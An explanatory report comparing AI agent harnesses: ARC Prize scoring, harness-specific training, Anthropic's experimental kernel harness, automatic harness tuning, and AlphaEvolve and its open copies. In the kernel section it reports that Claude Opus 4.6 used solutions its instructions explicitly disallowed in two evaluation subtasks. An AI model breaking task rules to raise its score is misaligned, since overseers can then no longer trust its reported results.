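ARC Prize considers the Standard score the like-for-like comparison because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface, deciding for itself what to write down.

This caution comes partly from its experience with specially built harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% with or without a harness. A score like 97.1% may reflect the harness designers' work more than the model's ability.

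This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter. Retained reasoning and compaction aren't specific to these games, since OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, and they worked on games the public had never seen. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so keeping the model's reasoning arguably makes the comparison with humans fairer.

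There was also some dispute about whether the original test treated developers equally. According to The Decoder, the main question was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

The Standard score is better for ranking models, as long as they all ran in that harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was a Standard score. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant for judging what an outside researcher can get out of Astra, because a paying customer can turn on the same settings.

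### How training fits a model to a harness

OpenAI says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, as it does in deployment. Training of this kind does little to teach a model to copy every insight into its visible reply. The Standard harness is neutral in that it gives every model the same interface, but that interface may resemble one model's training much more than another's.

This is an example of model–harness fit, or how well a model's behavior matches the tools, message formats and context rules of its harness. A developer can improve the fit by changing the harness or by training the model inside it. Outsiders can't retrain Astra or Claude, so it matters how much the training adds.

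Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Polar* for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with public weights. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving it 16 attempts at each bug. If two attempts fixed the bug, training made the choices in those two more likely and the choices in the other 14 less likely.

Researchers usually have to rebuild a harness inside their training software before they can do this. Polar instead leaves the harness unmodified and places a relay between it and the model, which passes messages and records the exact tokens the model produces. When the attempt ends, Polar tests the agent's fix and sends the recorded tokens and the result to the training program. Because Polar needs only the messages, it works even with harnesses whose source code is secret.

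Xu and colleagues trained the model on 293 bug-fixing tasks, separately in each of four harnesses, and then tested each trained version on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in:

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

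Qwen Code is the model's native harness, from the same developer. The model gained almost nothing there, probably because it already suited that harness. It gained most in Codex, whose tools and way of submitting a fix were new to it.

The 22.6 points mostly reflect how badly the untrained model did in Codex. Even after training, the model scored lower in Codex than the untrained model did in any of the other three harnesses. Training reduced the spread between the best and worst harness from about 31 points to 14, so it removed roughly half of the mismatch.

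The smaller gains are less certain. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so if the runs before and after training are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points. The gain in Qwen Code is too small to distinguish from zero, and the gain in Claude Code could be due to chance.

The results with Pi suggest that a native harness isn't always best. Before any training, the model did as well in Pi as in Qwen Code, and afterwards it did better. A model may need no special training for a harness whose tools are simple or familiar. Xu and colleagues tested each version only in the harness it was trained in, so the results don't show whether training in Codex made the model better or worse in other harnesses.

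### What outsiders can do without the weights

There is little sign that OpenAI trains its models in a secret harness very different from the ones it sells. If it did, customers might face a mismatch like that of Qwen in Codex. OpenAI says that its training matches ChatGPT and Codex, at least in how they handle context, and it would lose business if its models worked badly in those products.

Native harnesses don't seem to give leading models a consistent advantage either. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra in Codex and four other harnesses on three benchmarks of computer work. The best alternative beat Codex on all three, by 2 to 5 points. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of the benchmarks, by 1.1 and 3.5 points, but OpenHands beat Claude Code by 7.9 points on the other, a difference of only five tasks out of 63. Strong models probably cope with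 unfamiliar tools much better than a small one does, so Polar's 22.6 points is a poor estimate of what an outsider loses with Astra.

An outsider can also adapt the harness to the model. Li and colleagues found that Kimi K3 often sent edit commands without the text to insert. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures, which ended 48 of Kimi's runs. Without retraining, Kimi did best on all three benchmarks in openJiuwen, an open framework that handles such errors better, with leads of 5.6 to 11.1 points.

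Outsiders can also do the training with open models. Xu and colleagues have published their code, and *LEGO-RL* (2026) applies the same approach to a larger Qwen model in three coding harnesses. A university group could train a model to suit its own research tools, though it would start from a weaker model than Astra.

Developers keep one advantage over outsiders. If OpenAI invents a better way for agents to store results, it can train its next model to use it, while an outsider has to explain the method in a prompt and hope that the model follows it. The advantage from any one method may not last long. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up in developers' harnesses and then in the models themselves, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders would then benefit when they buy the next model, some months after the developer's staff do.

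## Anthropic's experimental kernel harness and automatic harness tuning

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had made a piece of code run 190 times faster in the company's standard test harness and 427 times faster in an experimental one. This single result is some of the best public evidence that a developer may have a better harness than the ones it sells. Anthropic hasn't explained how the experimental harness works. Outsiders can search for better harnesses automatically, which does improve results, but unevenly.

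### The kernel task

A kernel here is a small program that does one heavy calculation, such as multiplying two large matrices, on a particular chip. Training a model runs the same few kernels an enormous number of times, so a faster kernel saves time and money. In Anthropic's task, a model rewrites kernel code to make it faster and is scored on the speed-up.

Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about one hour to achieve a 4-fold speed-up, eight hours for 200-fold and 40 hours for 300-fold. By that estimate, Opus 4.6 matched roughly eight hours of expert work with the standard harness and more than 40 hours with the experimental one. Both results are the best from repeated runs. Anthropic ran each test of this kind 30 times, but its chart of individual runs leaves out the experimental harness, so outsiders can't compare the two harnesses' typical results.

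Anthropic used the task to help judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It thinks the 427-fold result suggests "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling rather than fundamental model limitations", meaning that the model could already do more than it did with the usual harness. It also cites the result as evidence that models with a highly effective harness may be close to fully automating that work.

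The card discloses almost nothing else about the harness. It describes the harness as "novel" and "experimental" but doesn't specify its tools, token budget or number of attempts, or whether researchers use it in their own work. The harness might manage context better, or it might just run many more attempts and keep the fastest kernel. The second would be much less interesting, since anyone with enough money can do that in a public harness.

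In two subtasks of a kernel evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions explicitly disallowed. Anthropic believes such faults don't change its overall assessment of the model, but it doesn't say whether either of the record speed-ups depended on a disallowed solution.

Anthropic also asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on harnesses and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Three said this was likely, and two said the model could already replace one. When Anthropic followed up, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" but was limited by its context, tools and harness, and that fixing this would take significant effort.

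### Mythos Preview and the training-code test

*Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside summary of the system card for the later model of that name, lists a 399-fold speed-up for kernel optimization. This is probably the same task, since it has the same name and belongs to the same group of automated research tests, but the summary doesn't identify the harness. If Anthropic used its standard harness, switching to the later model by itself produced 88% as much improvement as the experimental harness had given Opus 4.6.

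Anthropic has another, easily confused speed-up test, in which the model has to speed up code that trains a small language model using only CPUs. An expert's solution is 4 times faster than the original code, a speed-up Anthropic equates to four to eight hours of human work. Reported speed-ups rose from about 3-fold with earlier Claude models to 34-fold with Opus 4.6 and 52-fold with Mythos Preview. These results compare models, and Anthropic reports no experimental harness for the test, so the 52-fold figure isn't evidence of a hidden harness.

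The ratio between two scores also depends on the task. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the reported speed-up grew 2.1-fold on the kernel test but only 1.5-fold on the training-code test. A harness that doubles the score on one test may raise the score on the other much less.

### From faster code to faster research

If a calculation originally took 100 hours, a 190-fold speed-up would cut it to about 32 minutes and a 427-fold speed-up to about 14. The first kernel provides nearly all of the saving. The second still matters if the calculation runs constantly, because each run takes less than half as long as with the first.

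Amdahl's law limits the benefit even then, because the kernel is only part of a training run. If it takes up 40% of the run, making it 2.25 times faster makes the whole run only about 1.29 times faster. If researchers spend a quarter of a project waiting for such runs, the whole project goes about 6% faster. These shares are invented, but with realistic numbers, doubling the kernel speed-up won't double research output. The staff survey supports this, because the median respondent thought Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, while the same model sped up kernels 190-fold.

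The ratio can also understate the benefit. On Anthropic's scale, going from a 200-fold to a 300-fold speedup takes an expert another 32 hours, so the experimental harness may have saved a specialist most of a working week. But kernel work is unusually easy to automate because the computer can measure the speed of each attempt exactly, while an agent deciding which experiment is worth running has no such score to use.

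### How automatic tuning works

Engineers usually improve a harness by reading failed runs and changing the prompts or code. In automatic harness tuning, a model does this instead. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) traces the method from earlier systems, which could change only prompts, settings or the links between agents, to newer ones that rewrite the harness's code, including the parts that shorten the context or check the work before the agent stops. Evolutionary search over programs would instead rewrite the kernel itself.

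*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a typical loop:

1. Run the model on a set of tasks in the current harness and save the full record of each run.
2. Group the failures by cause, using the results of the automatic checker.
3. Ask the same model to propose small changes to the harness that address those causes.
4. Run each changed harness on the tasks that suggested the change, and on others that the proposer hasn't seen.
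5. Merge the changes that pass into the harness, log the rejected ones, and start again.

The model's weights and the checker stay fixed throughout. In the example of the crashed training jobs, the failures might include several runs in which a test job never started and the agent took the empty log to mean "no crash". The proposer could add a rule that the harness must confirm a job has started before showing its log. If the agent then finds the cause of the crash in more runs, and its performance on the unseen tasks doesn't drop, the rule stays.

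The unseen tasks matter because an agent's results vary from run to run. On 50 tasks with a true success rate of 50%, the measured score has a standard error of about 7 points. If a tuner tries 20 useless changes and the errors are independent, the best one will score about 13 points above the true rate on average. Without a check on unseen tasks, the tuner would adopt that change and report a large gain.

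### A benchmark of models that tune harnesses

In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested how well current models tune harnesses. They gave each model a small, deliberately untuned harness for another model and asked it to improve the harness. The tuning model could read complete records for one group of tasks, saw only an overall score for a second, and had no access to the third, which decided the result. It could run the equivalent of four full passes over each of the first two groups.

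Five models tuned harnesses for four kinds of work, both in OpenCode and in their own developers' harnesses. Ursekar and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that each model achieved. If the untuned harness scores *a* and the tuned one scores *b*, the gain is

(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

Converted back into scores, the average results for three of the models in OpenCode were:

| Task | Untuned | Tuned by GPT-5.6 Terra | Tuned by Kimi K3 | Tuned by Claude Opus 5 |
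|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 34% | 43% | 61% | 76% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of texts) | 46% | 47% | 55% | 72% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 24% | 27% | 33% | 46% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 0% | 17% | 28% | 47% |

The untuned GAIA harness didn't work at all, so any working harness counts as a gain. The other three untuned harnesses worked, but did no better than the weakest open-source harness that Ursekar and colleagues compared them with. Part of the improvement from tuning therefore only brought the harnesses up to the level of publicly available ones, and a group that already uses a good public harness should expect a smaller gain.

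The tuning model didn't need its developer's harness, which is the more encouraging result for outsiders. Across 20 pairings of a model and a task, OpenCode produced the better result in 11 and the developer's harness in 9. Claude Opus 5 did better in OpenCode than in Claude Code on all four tasks, and on three of them the difference exceeded the estimated measurement noise. Both GPT models, however, did much better in Codex on GAIA. Each combination had only two runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

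Switching the model changed the gain more than switching the harness did, by an average of 0.142 compared with 0.079. Successive releases also improved at tuning harnesses. On OfficeQA, the gain rose from 0.03 to 0.49 over five GPT releases. Outsiders should therefore get better at it as developers release better models, though developers' staff get the same improvement earlier.

The tuners rarely opened the detailed records of failed runs, and one made seven edits and then submitted the original harness. Most submitted harnesses scored lower on the hidden tasks than the best score from the tuner's search. Ursekar and colleagues can't tell whether the tuners had overfitted their harnesses to the visible tasks or the hidden tasks were harder.

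### Better odds or new abilities

A higher score after tuning could mean that the agent more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes, or that it solves problems it never could before. The first kind of gain is much less useful to a researcher who can check many attempts. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Elicitation or Expansion?*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

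1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If tuning raises *p* from 5% to 40%, the success rate with one attempt rises by 35 points. With 64 attempts, the untuned agent succeeds 96% of the time, so tuning can add at most 4 points. But if tuning raises *p* from zero, its advantage grows with more attempts.

Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read earlier versions of a harness, their scores and records of their runs, and propose new versions. Each tuning run had 20 rounds, with up to two proposals in each. The models inside the harnesses were much weaker than Opus 5, and their weights stayed fixed. Kim and colleagues then ran the original and tuned harnesses 64 or 128 times on every test problem, and compared the results with those from the original harness using a larger model or longer reasoning.

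On LawBench, where a model has to predict the criminal charges in a case, tuning the harness raised a 20-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate from 19% to 44%. A model six times larger scored 28% in the original harness. With 64 attempts per case, the small model solved 53% of the cases before tuning and 56% after it, while the larger model solved 60%. After tuning, the small model solved seven cases it had not solved before, but no longer solved four others. About 21 of the 25 percentage points gained on single attempts came from cases the model could already solve occasionally.

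Tuning did sometimes make new problems solvable, mainly when the agent could look for more information. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages, one question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched twice with roughly the same question and never found the producer's page in 128 runs. The tuned harness searched the second time for the name it had found in the first search. It found the page in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122.

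But the gains were smallest on the hardest problems. In a version of the HotpotQA experiment with looser limits on searches and model calls, the tuned harness did better than the original on hard questions with one attempt but did worse with 128. In the main experiment, the two harnesses chosen by tuning solved 71% and 73% of the hard questions within 128 attempts, compared with 71% for the original harness and 78% for a model four times larger. When Kim and colleagues tuned the harness again with more hard questions included, its success rate on single attempts rose from 57% to 59%, but it still solved only 73% within 128 attempts.

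Those percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 hard questions, in which case the gap between 73% and 78% would be two questions. Still, none of the 40 candidate harnesses from one tuning run beat the larger model on hard questions at any number of attempts. Results were better on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. Tuning raised the share of hard tasks solved within 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%, but the untuned harness also reached 92% when the model reasoned for longer.

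Anthropic's 190-fold and 427-fold figures are both the best of many attempts. Gains from tuning usually shrink when the agent gets many attempts, which makes the kernel result more impressive. If the experimental harness had no more attempts than the standard one, it probably helped Opus 4.6 find kernels that the model would hardly ever have found otherwise, but the comparison is much weaker evidence of this if the experimental harness had many more attempts.

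A tuned harness can also do worse than an untuned one on new tasks. Kim and colleagues tested a harness tuned on LawBench and two other classification tasks on three new ones. With 64 attempts, its solve rate was 6 to 11 points lower than the untuned harness's. The tuner had written a rule that allowed several answers whenever a task had at least 30 short labels. That rule suits criminal charges, but one new task required exactly one category for each bank customer's message, and the harness sometimes gave two. Anyone could find this rule by reading the code, which is easier than finding a similar change in a model's weights.

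### When tuning is worth the cost

Tuning costs money because every change has to be tested with new runs. Suppose a research group has 30 tasks for finding improvements and another 30 for checking them, and each run uses $50 of tokens. Four passes over both sets, as in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, would take 240 runs and cost $12,000. This leaves out the tuning model's own tokens, which Ursekar and colleagues didn't limit.

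If tuning costs *T* and raises the success rate from *p* to *p*′, it pays for itself once the total budget exceeds

*T* × *p*′ / (*p*′ − *p*)

For a rise from 40% to 50%, that is $60,000. A group with $30,000 would do better to use an existing harness and spend the money on research. If a harness is shared, though, one group can pay for the tuning and others can use the result, as long as their tasks are similar enough. Developers have the same advantage on a larger scale because they can spread the cost over all their researchers.

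Kernel work is well suited to outsiders who want to try automatic harness tuning, because each attempt gets an exact score, Opus 4.6 is publicly available, and the task doesn't require access to Anthropic's systems. They could look for a gain similar to Anthropic's without knowing its design, though a tuner might not find whatever Anthropic found. Tuning for open-ended research would be harder, because a group would first need a reliable way to score the results.

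### Training a model to do without the harness

A developer can also use a good harness to produce training data, so that the next model behaves the same way without the harness. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They first tuned a specialised harness for each of three kinds of work. Then they ran the small model in a minimal harness with only a command line, while a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed every proposed step using guidance from the matching specialised harness.

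If a step was sound, the reviewer let it through. If not, the reviewer replaced it with the smallest correction that the small model could have made itself. For example, when the model was about to declare a spreadsheet finished too early, the reviewer could substitute a command that checked the cells. The record kept the corrected step and its result but not the reviewer's comments. Ye and colleagues trained the small model on these records, then removed both the reviewer and the specialised harness:

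| Task | Minimal harness, before training | Specialised harness, before training | Minimal harness, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Simulated apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12% | 38% | 30% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The trained model also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens than the original model in the specialised harness, mostly because it no longer had to read long instructions at every step. Each row covers about 100 test tasks or fewer, so the trained model's small lead over the specialised harness could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 23.3% to 44.3% is much harder to explain by chance.

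Chemistry was the exception because its harness supplied not only good working habits but also facts about reactions and a tool for checking molecules. The training taught the model to run checks but couldn't teach it all of the chemistry. Copying a stronger model didn't work either. When Ye and colleagues trained the small model on GPT-5.6 Sol's own chemistry runs, it stayed at 12%. When they trained it on runs Sol had made in the specialised harness, it fell to 3%, because it kept calling tools it no longer had.

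*Training with Harnesses* (2026) found that a harness can even hinder a model that has absorbed its methods. On LawBench, the trained model had learned to recall possible charges and compare them. Restoring the old harness replaced this with a search for similar cases, which often clustered around an obvious but wrong charge.

Other work suggests a limit. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on records of a harness that combined many attempts at competition mathematics problems. The harness reached 43.6% with 85 model calls per problem, while the trained model, answering in a single pass, levelled off at about 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

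Their theoretical argument concerns finding a route through a network, such as a set of rooms connected by doors. With a harness, the model only has to answer whether a door leads directly from one room to another. The harness keeps a list of rooms to explore, asks the model about each door and works out whether there is a route to the exit. Without the harness, the model has to do all of this itself. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers. With at most a short chain of written reasoning, it can solve only a class of problems called TC⁰, under standard assumptions about its numerical precision. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, and most experts believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL. If they are right, no transformer limited to short reasoning can replace the harness on networks of every size. The proof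 doesn't cover longer reasoning, which closed the gap in a separate experiment on arithmetic.

The two sets of results can be reconciled because the models worked under different conditions. Ye and colleagues' trained model still worked in a loop, running commands and reading the results as many times as it needed, and it mainly had to learn habits such as checking its work. Gai and colleagues asked a model to do in one pass what the harness had done in dozens of calls. A developer can probably train good habits into its next model fairly quickly. A harness that improves results by making many attempts and combining them should stay useful longer, until models get larger or spend more time reasoning.

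Stronger models may not need the training. Ye and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the specialised harnesses they had tuned for the small Qwen model. Sol gained 1 point on spreadsheets and lost almost 2 on the simulated apps, but gained 16 in chemistry. By analogy, an internal harness that mainly enforces careful work could lose its value within a model generation or two, while one that supplies a company's unpublished experimental results could stay useful for years.

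An old harness can also work less well with a new model. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan et al., 2026) found that alternating between training a model and training its harness made them gradually less compatible, and that training them together worked better. Only someone who can change the weights can train them together, so an outsider who buys a new model has to tune the harness again.

If the 399-fold result did come from the standard harness, the experimental harness's lead on the kernel task lasted for only one major step in model capability. Most outsiders didn't benefit immediately, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Until Anthropic made a similarly strong model generally available, most customers who wanted a 400-fold speed-up from Claude would have needed a better harness for Opus 4.6.

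## AlphaEvolve and its open reimplementations

Google DeepMind has described one of its research harnesses in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it, whereas Anthropic disclosed almost nothing about its experimental kernel harness. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) presented a system that had set mathematical records and sped up the training of Google's models. Within months, outsiders had released free versions that matched it on at least one published problem. These versions did not reproduce the gains inside Google, which depended on code and data that outsiders don't have.

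### How the loop works

AlphaEvolve doesn't work through a task in one long session, as Claude Code does. It keeps a store of programs and repeatedly prompts models for better ones. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that returns one or more numbers. Each round has five steps:

1. The harness picks a parent program from the store, along with a few others as inspiration.
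2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or papers.
3. A model proposes changes, usually as pieces of old code to find and new code to put in their place.
4. The harness applies the changes and runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. It adds the new program and its score to the store.

DeepMind used a mix of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many ideas quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produced a better one. Many rounds run at the same time.

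A harness that always picked the best program as the parent would soon only refine one idea. AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods that avoid this. One keeps the best program of each of several kinds, and the other splits the stored programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. *ExpEvolve* (2026) used five islands for one open version and let programs migrate between them every 10 generations.

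Scoring can also happen in stages, so that a program has to pass a small test before the harness runs the full one. This matters because a full test may use a lot of compute. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours scoring a single program.

The AlphaEvolve paper tests which parts of the design help by removing them one at a time on two mathematical problems. One version gave the model the same starting program every time, so nothing could evolve, and another left the background out of the prompt. Both did clearly worse than the full system on both problems. Using only a small model also worsened results on the one problem where it was tested. The evolutionary loop therefore improves on repeated sampling, and a better model also helps.

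### Records in mathematics

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Over 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and did worse for two. Some of its other records are much smaller improvements, such as lowering the upper bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős by a few millionths.

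In many of these cases, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for the answer instead of evolving the answer directly. The harness gave each program the best construction found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs made large gains from a poor starting point, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

### The copies and the circle problem

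The follow-up paper *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open implementations that appeared after AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. OpenEvolve stays close to the original design, with many of the same features, such as a program database, a mix of models and the ability to evolve whole files of code (Hugging Face, *OpenEvolve*). ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to find good programs in fewer attempts and is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

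Developers often test these systems on a problem from the AlphaEvolve paper. The task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a paper on a later system that also trains the model during the search, lists the record before AlphaEvolve as 2.634, AlphaEvolve's score as 2.63586276, and ShinkaEvolve's as 2.635983283. AlphaEvolve improved on the old record by about 0.07%, and ShinkaEvolve improved on AlphaEvolve by less than 0.005%.

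A lead that small could come from the scoring rules. AlphaEvolve's scorer allows no overlap at all, while ShinkaEvolve's tolerates errors of up to 10⁻⁷ and OpenEvolve's up to 10⁻⁶. But shrinking every radius by the tolerance removes any overlap, and for 26 circles this costs at most

26 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0000026

ShinkaEvolve's lead is about 0.00012, so it survives the correction easily. It is a real improvement, though a practically worthless one.

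*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports passing AlphaEvolve's score on this problem after trying at most 150 programs. AlphaEvolve typically needed thousands, though that figure is not specific to this problem. OpenEvolve's project page shows a run of 460 generations and describes the result as matching published benchmarks.

Costs are harder to compare because the developers rarely publish them in the same form. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open system, reports a good trade-off between quality and cost with open-weight models. But its comparison with AlphaEvolve relies on AlphaEvolve's published results, so it doesn't show which search was cheaper.

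There is also a comparison that holds the model fixed, which the record scores don't do. Wizwand's *Mathematical Optimization on Circle Packing Square n=26*, a third-party table with results from February 2026, lists four open systems with the same two models:

| System | GPT-5, best | GPT-5, average | Gemini 3 Pro, best | Gemini 3 Pro, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.541 | 2.531 | 2.541 | 2.541 |
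| ShinkaEvolve | 2.541 | 2.464 | 2.636 | 2.622 |
| GEPA | 2.628 | 2.613 | 2.621 | 2.620 |
| AdaEvolve | 2.636 | 2.629 | 2.636 | 2.632 |

Only AdaEvolve, a 2026 successor, reached AlphaEvolve's level with both models. OpenEvolve fell short of the old record of 2.634 with either one, although its project page reports a match. ShinkaEvolve reached the top score with Gemini 3 Pro but did no better than OpenEvolve with GPT-5. Three of the eight best scores are exactly 2.541, which suggests that those searches got stuck on the same arrangement. The results show that a record reported by a system's developers is a poor guide to what another group will get from it. They aren't a reliable ranking, because the settings or budget may have suited some systems better than others.

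### What a match proves

The copies show at least that AlphaEvolve's score on this problem didn't require Google's code. A published description, some engineering and publicly available models were enough. If the harness had relied on a secret component, the copies would probably have scored lower. The match is still weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons.

Developers who reimplemented AlphaEvolve knew what score to aim for. Sharma, in *OpenEvolve*, cites the AlphaEvolve paper as showing that about 2.635 was achievable, and set out to match or exceed it. *Helix* (2026), which combines evolution with reinforcement learning, includes AlphaEvolve's result of 2.635 in its prompt, along with geometric hints, such as that the best arrangements often need circles of different sizes. DeepMind was trying to beat the old record of 2.634 and couldn't know whether a better arrangement existed.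 If a search stalls at 2.60, someone reimplementing AlphaEvolve knows that the harness or the prompt is at fault and keeps adjusting them, whereas someone working on an open problem might reasonably conclude that 2.60 is close to the best possible.

Google also published its record-breaking constructions and the code that verifies them. Models trained since then may have seen these constructions, much as some coding agents have found published fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Pro. This is less of a concern for ShinkaEvolve than for later systems, because it appeared only four months after the AlphaEvolve paper.

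Most of the copies also ran on models newer than Gemini 2.0. A better model might make up for a worse harness, and ShinkaEvolve's very different results with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro show how much the model can matter. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run a copy with the models AlphaEvolve used.

Circle packing is also not representative, and its scores alone would suggest that the open systems had caught up everywhere. *CodeEvolve* compares its system with AlphaEvolve's published results on nine problems, and the system matched or beat them on five. CodeEvolve also did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems when all three had the same budget, so the choice between open systems makes some difference.

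### How much of the work the scorer does

A complete scorer for the circle problem fits in a few lines of code. It checks that each circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlaps, then adds up the radii. It runs in a tiny fraction of a second and always gives the same arrangement the same score. Because it scores only the arrangement, a plausible but incorrect argument can't affect the result.

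Ordinary mathematical software can also do part of the search. If a program proposes only the centres *C*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), the best radii *r*ᵢ are the solution to

maximise Σ *r*ᵢ, subject to *r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ ≤ |*C*ᵢ − *C*ⱼ| and *r*ᵢ ≤ min(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, 1 − *x*ᵢ, 1 − *y*ᵢ)

This is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly. In the version of the task that *ExpEvolve* describes, the starting code already includes such a solver to compute the radii, so the model only has to find a good way to choose 52 coordinates.

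The evolved programs also do a lot of searching themselves. An example in *EvoAlloc* (2026) tries at least five starting layouts and runs up to 35,000 steps of simulated annealing on each, making random changes and sometimes accepting a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck. With five layouts, that is up to 175,000 steps from a single program. ShinkaEvolve's best program also combines simulated annealing with a standard optimiser. A count of 150 programs therefore measures how often the system called the model, but is a poor measure of how many arrangements it tried.

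An exact scorer makes it easier to reimplement a harness differently, because developers can see immediately whether each change helped. If a new rule for choosing parents is worse, the scores drop, so nobody has to read transcripts to evaluate it. Open-ended research has no such signal, which also makes automatic tuning harder.

A more efficient harness is worth more when scoring is expensive. In the circle problem, scoring costs almost nothing, so extra evaluations add little to the bill. If each evaluation instead took 100 compute-hours at $2 an hour, scoring 2,000 programs would cost $400,000, and scoring 150 would cost $30,000. ShinkaEvolve's low evaluation count could matter a lot for such experiments, if it carries over from the circle problem.

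Writing the scorer can be the hardest part of using AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems that AlphaEvolve made progress on in the 2025 paper, and advised on how to set them up. *OpenEvolve Talk for Applied AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the need for "human ingenuity in formulating the problem" among the method's limits. Reimplementations that reuse a problem from the AlphaEvolve paper start with this work already done.

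### Google's own systems

The gains inside Google are closer to the productivity that outsiders want to match, and they are much harder to copy. Novikov and colleagues report four:

| System | Result | How Google scored or checked the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulator built from past workloads, then tests on recent ones |
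| Matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | Running time on Google's TPU chips, with inputs collected from the kernel's users |
| FlashAttention, a kernel for running models | 32% faster | Running time, checks on random inputs, and a final review by experts |
| Arithmetic circuit for a new TPU | Removed unnecessary bits | Formal checks and review by the chip's designers |

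The gain in scheduling is the easiest to follow, because the paper prints the evolved function. When a job arrives, let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The function gives the machine a score of

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. A job that would use half of each gets −3. One that would use 80% of the processing power and 20% of the memory gets −5.25, because it would leave plenty of memory that no later job could use for lack of processing power.

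Any outsider can easily copy that formula, but testing whether it helps on another cluster is harder. Finding it required Google's existing scheduling rule as a starting point and a simulator fed with records from Google's data centres. An outsider with ShinkaEvolve and the same model still couldn't have run the search. With the model held fixed, the difference is the connection to internal systems rather than the harness.

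The kernel result also depends on internal data. Google collected real input sizes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the improvement generalised. Novikov and colleagues say the search took days instead of the months engineers would normally have spent. By Amdahl's law, a 23% kernel speed-up that cuts total training time by 1% implies that the kernel accounts for about 5% of training time.

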